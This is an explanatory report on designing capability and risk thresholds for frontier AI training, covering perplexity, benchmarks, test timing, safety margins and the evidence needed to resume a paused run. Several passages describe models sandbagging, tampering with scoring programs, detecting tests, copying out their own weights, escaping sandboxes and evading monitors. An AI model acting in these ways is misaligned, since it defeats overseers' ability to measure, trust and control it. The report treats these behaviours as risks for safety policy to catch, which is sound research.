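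A change of tokenizer can distort comparisons even within one series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the graph would hide some real progress. The researcher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI has admitted that its test set is small.

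#### What a perplexity limit would catch

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Written reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the published graph differ little, although the models are almost three years apart and OpenAI developed its reasoning models in that time. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected hardly any of this progress. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the figures improved quickly again.

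Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and people couldn't use the values on the graph to predict which abilities would appear. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted that. Mowshowitz asks how much of the relationship is causal, because nearly everything about these models improves over time. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers also said a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

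The lowest achievable score is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to go with larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20% of the avoidable error, and moving from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove 40%. If the floor were 0.30, the same two steps would remove only 8% and 10%. Limits at equal intervals could therefore allow jumps in ability that differ greatly and by an unknown amount.

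These objections weaken perplexity as a measure of danger, but a large fall in it is still a reason to look for new abilities, even when every existing test gives a reassuring result. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, was less sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

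A developer could get around a binding limit by stopping pretraining just above it and putting its remaining effort into reinforcement learning. It could also leave out data that resembled the test text, which would worsen the score but do little harm to the abilities it wanted. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal are therefore essential.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. It measures something closer to harm than perplexity does, since the tasks can resemble real cyberattacks or laboratory problems, but its scores become informative later in training. A pretrained model continues text and often won't attempt a task usefully until it has had some post-training, so a low score on an early checkpoint may only mean that post-training has not yet brought out the ability.

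The score also depends on how the testers run the test. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. The 89% figure is the relevant one when an attacker can try ten times. A milestone of "50% of tasks solved" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed.

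Some organisations combine several benchmarks into one figure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company considers it the most useful summary of its kind for comparing models, but warns that it may not suit every use. The index would be a poor trigger for a safety duty because, with nine equally weighted tests, a 30-point jump in one dangerous skill would raise the average by only 3.3 points. A milestone for cyberattack capability therefore needs a test of that specific skill.

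Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. They are too high if the answers have leaked into the training data. They are too low if testers put little effort into elicitation, and a developer hoping to stay under a milestone has a reason not to try harder. The model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework allows for either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on the true result. An upper bound is easier to build into a milestone, but somebody still has to choose it. Benchmarks also saturate once models can solve nearly every task.

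A high benchmark score may not show how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. Developers therefore tend to describe a broader ability in words and use benchmark results as evidence about it.

### Capabilities described in words

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies its High and Critical levels to three areas. OpenAI chose areas where AI could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable in advance through capability tests, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

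| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
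| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Fully automates AI research and development |

At the Critical level, OpenAI's duty during development is the same in all three areas. It must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, the halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, even if it has not installed or tested them. A stricter rule would require both before development resumed. The framework's general requirement of safeguards during development still applies, so specifying them is not enough to meet the company's whole obligation.

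OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said in September 2026 that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change the threshold definitions.

Describing an ability in words lets a rule refer directly to what people fear and can cover methods that no benchmark includes, but people may disagree about what the words mean. The British government proposed testing thresholds by whether several observers "with access to the same information would agree" that a model has met them (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). The High level for self-improvement would probably fail this test, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a model is as useful as a good mid-career engineer.

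OpenAI made its Critical threshold for self-improvement more precise by naming two indicators. The leading indicator is a research agent with superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Speed is easier to check than superhuman ability, but the evidence arrives late. If the pace has to last three months, for example, 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate will have been made before the halt begins.

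### Precursor capabilities

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants standard definitions of precursor capabilities (he writes "precursory"), the smaller abilities a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. To copy itself to an outside computer, for example, a model would have to find its own weights, gain access to them, and send them out without being blocked. Testers can check for each of these abilities separately. If the model lacks one, and no other route exists, it cannot copy itself.

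A duty could begin when a model acquires a stated component of an ability, well before it has the full ability. Pistillo argues that components are clearer to test than broad descriptions and easier for outsiders to verify. If every developer used the same list, their results would also be comparable. He suggests that companies first agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that national or international standards organisations then develop it. Company policies and laws could refer to the finished standard.

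Pistillo considers several objections. Experts may not know which components matter or may never agree on them, and the list would need frequent updates. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Sharpening the existing thresholds might also be easier. He replies that people could start with the components they already agree on, and that a small consortium can write a first version for a formal body to adopt later, as happened with a standard for the energy efficiency of servers.

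The reply addresses delay better than missing knowledge. A component is necessary only for the routes the drafters have thought of. A model that could not find its own weights might persuade an employee to send them, and a test of the listed steps would miss this. A model that has every component may also lack the full ability. If it managed each of five independent steps 80% of the time, it would complete all five only 33% of the time. Precursors are therefore better for triggering closer examination than for showing that a model is safe or dangerous.

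### Estimated risk

Even a perfect test of capability would leave out much of what determines risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticises capability thresholds as a proxy that captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors, such as who might attack and with what means. This makes a particular safeguard harder to justify, because the threshold isn't tied to a specific way harm could occur. The paper also finds that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and cover its tools and access less systematically. During training, tools and access can change from one day to the next while the model's ability stays almost the same.

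The alternative is to state how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

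Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. First, someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities and other factors could lead to harm. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable, given a set of safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage. Ten criminal groups would use the model if they could, and each now has a 0.01% chance of succeeding at such an attack in a year. The acceptable increase for each group depends on how the groups would get access.

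| Situation | Groups with access, on average | Acceptable increase per group | Chance of success at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release without safeguards | 10 | 0.01 points | 0.02% |
| Public release, with safeguards that stop nine groups | 1 | 0.1 points | 0.11% |
| In training, with a 1% yearly chance that thieves take the weights and supply all ten groups | 0.1 | 1 point | 1.01% |

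In each situation, the acceptable increase in a group's chance of success is 0.1 points divided by the average number of groups with access to the model. Without safeguards, a release would be unacceptable once the model more than doubled a group's chance of success. Developers could keep training the same model, because few criminals would obtain it. The capability threshold for each situation would be the test result at which experts expected the model to raise a group's chance of success by the acceptable amount.

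The example also shows the method's weakness. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, every acceptable increase would be ten times smaller, and nobody has an accurate count. The last row covers only theft, so it leaves out the possibility that a model in training attacks someone itself, and an analyst who ignored that possibility would underestimate the risk.

Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in risk thresholds. Like other limits set in advance, they guard against choosing a criterion to fit the result. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, lets a developer compare biological and cyber risks and spend its safety budget where it reduces harm most. Risk thresholds also don't prescribe particular safeguards, so they need not become outdated when better ones appear.

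However, a developer can adjust uncertain estimates to reach the answer it wants, and the result may look more scientific than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having a different person estimate each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure. People would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

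Developers can also get a low figure by choosing a convenient baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers measure the extra risk a model adds, but they use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If ten successive models each added 10% to the risk left by the one before, every step might look tolerable, yet the total risk would grow to 2.6 times its starting value. Measuring against a fixed baseline would show that total increase. OpenAI's High levels use fixed baselines in two areas, comparing biological and chemical assistance with the tools available in 2021 and research assistance with the company's researchers in 2024.

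Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies for now base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Risk thresholds should help determine where to set the capability thresholds, and may be one of several considerations in a particular decision. They argue that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, since the public bears much of the harm.

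### Matching the measure to the purpose

One rule can use several of these measures at different points. It might select training runs by compute, track perplexity and benchmark scores during each run, and use a written description of a dangerous ability to determine which safeguards the model needs.

| Measure | When it becomes readable | Purpose it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Selecting the runs that need early security and closer testing | Takes no account of better algorithms or longer reasoning at use |
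| Perplexity | Throughout pretraining | Warning of large advances, including abilities nobody is testing for | Misses most gains from post-training; developers need a common test text |
| Benchmark scores | Once a checkpoint can attempt the tasks | Frequent checks for a known ability | Depends on elicitation; answers can leak into training data |
| Precursor capabilities | Before the full dangerous ability appears | Starting a deeper assessment early | Covers only the routes to harm that drafters foresaw |
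| Capabilities described in words | After tests and expert judgement | Deciding which safeguards a model needs | Observers can disagree about whether a model qualifies |
| Estimated risk | Roughly before training, with revisions as tests and safeguards change | Setting capability thresholds and checking major decisions | Rests on uncertain estimates that a developer can adjust |

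## Timing the checks and keeping a milestone valid as models improve

Whatever measure a rule uses, the model has to be tested before it becomes dangerous. The drafter therefore has to decide when developers must test and how far below the dangerous level a result should trigger a warning. Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure, sometimes within a year, so the rule needs a way to replace a milestone that no longer works.

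### When to test

A rule can require tests after a fixed increase in compute, on fixed dates, when a model moves to a new stage, or when something looks unusual. The first frameworks relied heavily on compute. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic had decided that September to test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a run, and also every three months.

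Both companies counted *effective compute*, which takes better methods into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in performance equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times as much training compute. A developer first measures how scores rise with compute under the old method. Suppose each doubling adds 5 points, and a new model with a better method and twice the baseline's compute scores 15 points more than the baseline. The old method would have needed three doublings to gain 15 points, so effective compute has risen eightfold and a test is overdue under Anthropic's rule.

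An estimate of effective compute is only as accurate as the scores used to calculate it. In 2023 Anthropic suggested using the model's loss, or log-perplexity, on a test text. By 2025 it planned to combine several datasets in areas such as coding and science, and it called the method an open research question. It had no way to convert gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools into compute, so it measured those by time instead, and six months' worth was enough to require a full assessment.

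The time limit will often require a test before the compute limit does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. If that gain took a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months and a twofold increase just under four. Within a single run, these increases come much faster. A 100-day run that spends the same compute every day and ends with six times its predecessor's total reaches twice the predecessor's total on day 33 and four times on day 67. But a run that ends at 3.9 times its predecessor's total needs no test under the fourfold rule.

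SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, preferred OpenAI's interval. In feedback to the company, it cited research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI concluded that some other ability might change a model's risk over a threefold increase or less. With checks at every fourfold increase, at least one would happen during a fivefold emergence, though the ability might be barely detectable at that point, but a threefold emergence could be missed entirely. Checks at every twofold increase would catch a threefold emergence at least once, but they require twice as many tests (six instead of three on the way to 64 times the compute) and could still miss an ability that emerges over less than a twofold increase.

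Testing on fixed dates is also useful because a model can become more dangerous without further training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones, so it makes sense to retest a model even if it hasn't changed. Deciding how often to retest is harder, since Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed work.

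Tests at a change of stage take place just before the model gains more access to people and systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide release, so developers can test for it shortly before then. Autonomous action, deception and theft by a sophisticated attacker can all cause harm earlier. A rule that required tests only at changes of stage would leave these risks unexamined throughout a long reinforcement learning run.

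Continuous monitoring can partly fill that gap. Developers can follow perplexity and quick benchmarks during training and investigate any sharp departure from the usual pattern. The Forum advises investigating unexpectedly low scores too, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of the skills whose lack holds attackers back take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and full attack simulations need so many resources that developers may be unable to run them for every model. Developers can therefore use the quick tests to decide when to run the slow ones. The Forum concedes that assessing models during training still poses unsolved technical problems.

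Anthropic's 2025 policy called for continuous checks in one situation. If a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, staff would monitor the next model during pretraining and pause the run once its effective compute matched the first model's.

Current frameworks leave more of the timing to events and judgement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 calls for tests during development and before deployment, with periodic deeper studies to confirm that the quick tests are sound. Besides its Risk Reports every three to six months, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That determination may come well after the model acquired the abilities that create the risk.

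METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, keeps the older intervals. Once a model passes certain benchmark scores, the developer must run a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before each increase in scale, it must also argue that the next round of training will not cross a dangerous threshold without protections in place. The leading companies have the strongest reasons to keep a fixed maximum interval, because their models are the most likely to show an ability nobody has seen before. They could still test earlier whenever their monitoring gave them reason to.

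### Setting the safety margin

Between two checks, nobody knows exactly what the model can do. The alarm has to be low enough that a model which narrowly passes one check is still below the danger level at the next. A model just under the alarm level will, by the next check, have reached almost the alarm level multiplied by the growth in between. Keeping that product at or below the danger level gives:

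alarm level = danger level ÷ growth between checks

If ability doubles every d months and the checks are t months apart, then:

growth between checks = 2^(t/d)

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

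Suppose a drafter considers a horizon of 32 hours dangerous (a figure invented for this example) and requires checks every three months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between checks, so the alarm should be set at 32 / 1.68 ≈ 19 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows by slightly more than a factor of two, so the alarm should be set at just under 16 hours.

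| Time between checks | Alarm if ability doubles every four months | Alarm if ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 26.9 hours | 25.2 hours |
| Three months | 19.0 hours | 15.7 hours |
| Three months, plus one month to finish the tests | 16.0 hours | 12.4 hours |
| Six months | 11.3 hours | 7.7 hours |

The third row matters if training continues while staff run the tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month, and a model can improve a good deal in that time. The last row shows that with a longer interval, the alarm must be set much lower, so many more models will trigger it.

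Current tests also limit where an alarm can be set. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An alarm at 19 hours would be outside that range, so the drafter would have to choose a lower one or wait for longer tasks.

An alarm based on the average rate of growth can miss a faster jump. In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours). Anthropic's essay gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released the following February. Suppose the danger level had been 10 hours, with checks every three months and an assumed doubling time of four months. The alarm would have been set at 5.9 hours. Opus 4.5 would not have triggered it, and Opus 4.6 would already have been past the danger level. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered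 recent values by up to 20%, but a lower figure for Opus 4.5 would make the jump larger.

These trends come from comparing finished models, and capabilities may grow quite differently within one training run. Anthropic noted in 2023 that performance may not rise steadily with compute in the middle of a run. Reinforcement learning could also cause a burst of progress that a developer could not predict from trends between releases. A developer can estimate the pace from checkpoints of its earlier runs, but those estimates become unreliable when it changes its methods, which is also when surprises are most likely.

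Anthropic's first policy applied the same reasoning to effective compute. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase and meant to set its alarms a factor of six below the danger level. A model just under the alarm at one check would be at most four times the alarm level at the next, which left a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 for training to continue during the tests. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but SaferAI objected that they might not improve smoothly.

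The 2025 policy put some of the margin in one person's hands. If a model fell barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. A drafter could turn this into a formula by letting the latest result set the date of the next check:

time to next check = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ current level)

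With a danger level of 32 hours and a doubling time of four months, a model at 4 hours would need another check in a year, one at 16 hours in four months, and one at 24 hours in about seven weeks. The developer would have to start early enough to finish the tests by the due date. This schedule tests models more often as they approach the danger level, but a single result that is much too low would also delay the next check, so the rule should keep a maximum interval between checks.

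### How a milestone loses its meaning

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Someone setting a milestone of 50% in 2025 might have thought it was distant. Once a test is saturated, every new model reaches the milestone, and evaluators cannot use the score to tell which models need stronger safeguards.

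Part of the change in that score came from changes to the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections alone can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but smaller differences matter when a milestone is set at a precise score.

Faulty problems can also keep models from ever reaching a milestone. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks (covered in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026, and by The Decoder). OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect model could honestly score only about 84%, too low to reach a milestone of 85%.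 The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could inflate their scores.

Elicitation can change a score more than a new generation of models does. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for Astra on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can take into account at once. If the milestone were 80%, only the second result would start the duty.

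The score from the standard software is fairer for comparing companies, and the Foundation uses it for that purpose. For a safety rule, the higher score is the better guide, because it shows what the model can do with tools its developer already has. Developers don't always test for a model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Safety training can also hide an ability by making the model refuse a dangerous task that it could do, so Anthropic's 2025 policy called for tests on versions without such training.

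METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the range can become. It gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, and METR did not consider the figures robust. In the earlier example, the lowest value is below both three-month alarms and the middle one is more than twice the danger level, so a rule that referred only to "METR's time horizon" would not settle whether training could continue.

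When a model cheats, its score depends on how the cheating is counted. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, tampers with the scoring program on 20 and fails the other 30. Its score is 50% if the analyst counts tampering as failure, 70% if tampering counts as success, and 62.5% if those 20 tasks are discarded. None of these scores is simply correct, because tampering is evidence of skill, though perhaps not of the skill the task was meant to measure. Tampering is also a reason for concern whatever the score. The rule for counting it should be set before anyone sees the results.

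A model that recognises a test creates a harder problem, because its score may look normal. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned model one level above those it was then preparing for might know enough to hide its abilities in some tests. In its 2026 policy, it acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Analysts can correct for a faulty test question once they find it, and they can usually see cheating in the records of what the model did, but those records may show no sign that a model held back.

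### Keeping milestones useful

A developer can prepare harder tests before the current ones saturate and keep them private so that the answers don't leak into training data. Anthropic applied the same idea to whole milestones in its first policy, promising to define each level's warning signs before training models at the level below. By May 2025, when it brought its third level of safeguards into force, the company had described the next dangerous abilities in words, but it still promised more information about the safeguards they would require in a future update. Reserve tests help with saturation and leaks, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise its replacement.

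Expiry dates force someone to review a milestone. If ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so an expiry date much more than a year away would be hard to defend. The consequence of expiry matters more than the date. If an expired milestone simply lapses, a developer benefits from failing to agree on a new one, whereas having to treat the threshold as crossed until a replacement exists gives it a strong reason to finish the work. A test could also expire by score, so that it no longer counted as reassurance once a model solved, say, 80% of it.

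Using several indicators makes a rule less dependent on any one of them. Under METR's template, a model counts as "pre-frontier" only if it scores below the limit on every listed benchmark, so one high score is enough to bring in the stricter duties. The number of indicators that must agree strongly affects the rates of false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose there are five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real danger. If one positive result is enough to trigger the rule, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 23%, but a real danger is almost certain to be detected. If all five tests must be positive, false alarms become very rare, but the chance of detecting a real danger falls to about 59%.

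| Alarm goes off when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is positive | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two are positive | 2% | Over 99.9% |
| All five are positive | Far below 0.1% | 59% |

Requiring two positive results looks best here, but real tests are rarely independent. All five scores would fall together if elicitation were poor or if the model detected that it was being tested. The indicators should therefore be of different kinds, such as perplexity, benchmarks and studies with human experts. SaferAI also raised the concern that a model just below the limit in every area may be more dangerous than one over the limit in a single area, yet a rule that examines each area separately would let the first model through.

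Milestones that describe an outcome, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of attack, don't saturate as benchmarks do, because testers can change their methods while the wording stays the same. But these milestones are still ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, which was one of its thresholds. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the threshold alone. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. METR's template takes a different approach and ties the outcome to measurable scores. The developer publishes the scores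 below which it is confident that a model lacks the ability, and separately the scores it would expect from a model that has it. The range between them is openly uncertain, and a rule can require closer study of models that fall within it.

#### Revision and the risk of loosening

All of these remedies require someone to revise the rule, and a developer that revises its own rule may be tempted to weaken it. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI described the risk levels as speculative and promised to refine them. The 2025 version is stricter in some respects and weaker in others.

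| Area | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical if a model finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Critical if it does so in many well-protected critical systems | Stricter |
| Biology and chemistry | Critical if a model enables anyone to create a known threat | High if it enables novices with basic training to do so | Looser |
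| AI research | Critical if a model researches fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold efficiency gain | Critical if it is a superhuman researcher, or sustains five times the 2024 pace for several months | Probably looser |
| Persuasion | Four risk levels | Not a tracked area | Looser |

Anthropic's record is also mixed. The company issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In May 2025, the month it brought the third level of safeguards into force, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that the level's security had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been reasonable, but the timing would worry anyone who suspects that companies relax duties that are about to bind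 them.

The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to change its tests after an alarm. If Anthropic lacked the next level of safeguards, it had to pause training and analyse the model. If it then found that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the danger level, it could write new tests and resume training once it had updated the policy with the board's approval. Any system of early alarms needs a provision like this, since many of the alarms will be false. But the company would be judging its own alarm while an expensive training run was paused. SaferAI feared a cruder response, in which a developer goes back to the last checkpoint, changes the training data and tries again until the model passes. That would select for models that do well on the test, and possibly for ones that behave differently outside it.

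The usual protection against a developer weakening its own rules is to make changes public. METR's template requires a committee to approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and the developer to publish them with a record of earlier versions. Anthropic also publishes its changes, and says it will strive not to lower its safety goals merely because it can't meet them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards Anthropic's policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Publication lets outsiders see when a developer weakens a rule, but doesn't prevent it.

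A drafter could make a milestone harder to loosen than to tighten. A stricter milestone might take effect at once, while a looser one would need published reasons, a waiting period and the consent of someone outside the company, and would never apply to a training run already under way. The drawback is that some bad requirements would last longer, perhaps including those that Karnofsky criticised in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Drafters can limit this by stating, when they set a milestone, what evidence would show that it is too strict. A company that wanted to relax the rule would then have to produce that evidence rather than just argue that the rule had become inconvenient.

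## Setting the evidence required to continue training

A rule that can stop a training run must also specify what would let the developer continue. Company policies are much less precise about this than about triggers. They describe dangerous abilities at length, but usually allow development to continue once the remaining risk is "acceptable" or the safeguards are "sufficient".

### The circularity objection

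Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, training halted at the Critical level may resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it defines as those that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This standard is circular because it does not specify what makes training safe enough to resume. Even if the company's advisory group, leadership and board committee all did their jobs, an outsider would not know what evidence had satisfied them.

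Other policies also leave the required evidence unspecified. In an early comparison of three frameworks, METR found that they set conditions for halting if safeguards were "insufficient to manage the risks". *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic as promising to explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind named the internal councils that would approve its response to an alert, but not the evidence they would need to see.

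OpenAI said that its 2025 update contained "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficient safeguards. However, The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's leaders were still proposing that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor the model. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which suggests that developers don't have such definitions yet.

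Security is a partial exception. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's security levels, which describe the attackers that defences of the model weights must withstand, and a specialist can test defences against those descriptions. Numbers also appear elsewhere, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, but they set how fast people must act, not how good the safeguards must be.

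The objection is largely right, but a vague condition can become clearer with use. Courts regularly apply words like "reasonable", and each published judgment makes the next one easier to predict. Developers could build a similar record by publishing what evidence they accepted, what they rejected and why, so that each review doesn't have to interpret the condition from scratch.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett came closer to a separate test for resuming in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing. This makes sense because a pause usually means that the developer was wrong about something in the model. A drafter might pause training if more than one escape attempt in 100 succeeded, and resume only with evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. Alaga and Schuett don't define which precautions would be adequate for each dangerous ability, so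 a drafter would still have to supply the numbers.

The rule also needs a default for inconclusive evidence. In Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the security researcher Sean Heelan complains that OpenAI treats reinforcement learning as mandatory and incidents as something to minimize. He thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he considers unbounded damage very different. His distinction helps define "acceptable", but applying it requires an estimate of the worst case.

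### A fixed list of tests

In a hypothetical example, a developer pauses a reinforcement learning run because a checkpoint solved 62% of a set of cyberattack tasks, above an alarm level of 60%. Staff then test the safeguards. They give the model 300 opportunities to break out of its sandbox, and it never does. They plant 200 violations in its activity records, and the monitor, a second AI model that watches the first, catches 188, or 94%. The sandboxes also share a store of downloaded software, and nobody has checked whether the model could use it to pass messages between sandboxes.

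The drafter of a fixed list sets the tests and pass marks in advance. Suppose the list requires no sandbox escapes in 300 trials and a monitor that catches at least 95% of 200 planted violations. The run passes the sandbox test, but the monitor catches 188 violations, two too few, so training stays paused. The developer knows what to fix, so it improves the monitor and repeats the test with new violations. The monitor catches 192, and training resumes. The shared store was not on the list, so it remains untested.

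The list should also limit how often the developer may retake a test. A monitor with a true detection rate of 94% would pass by catching 190 or more of 200 violations about 34% of the time. If the developer could try three times without changing anything, it would pass at least once about 71% of the time. A sensible rule would require a documented improvement before each retake, or count all the attempts together.

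#### What a clean record proves

Some failures are so serious that the natural pass mark is zero. But a test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, and the number of trials determines how much it does prove. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

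(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

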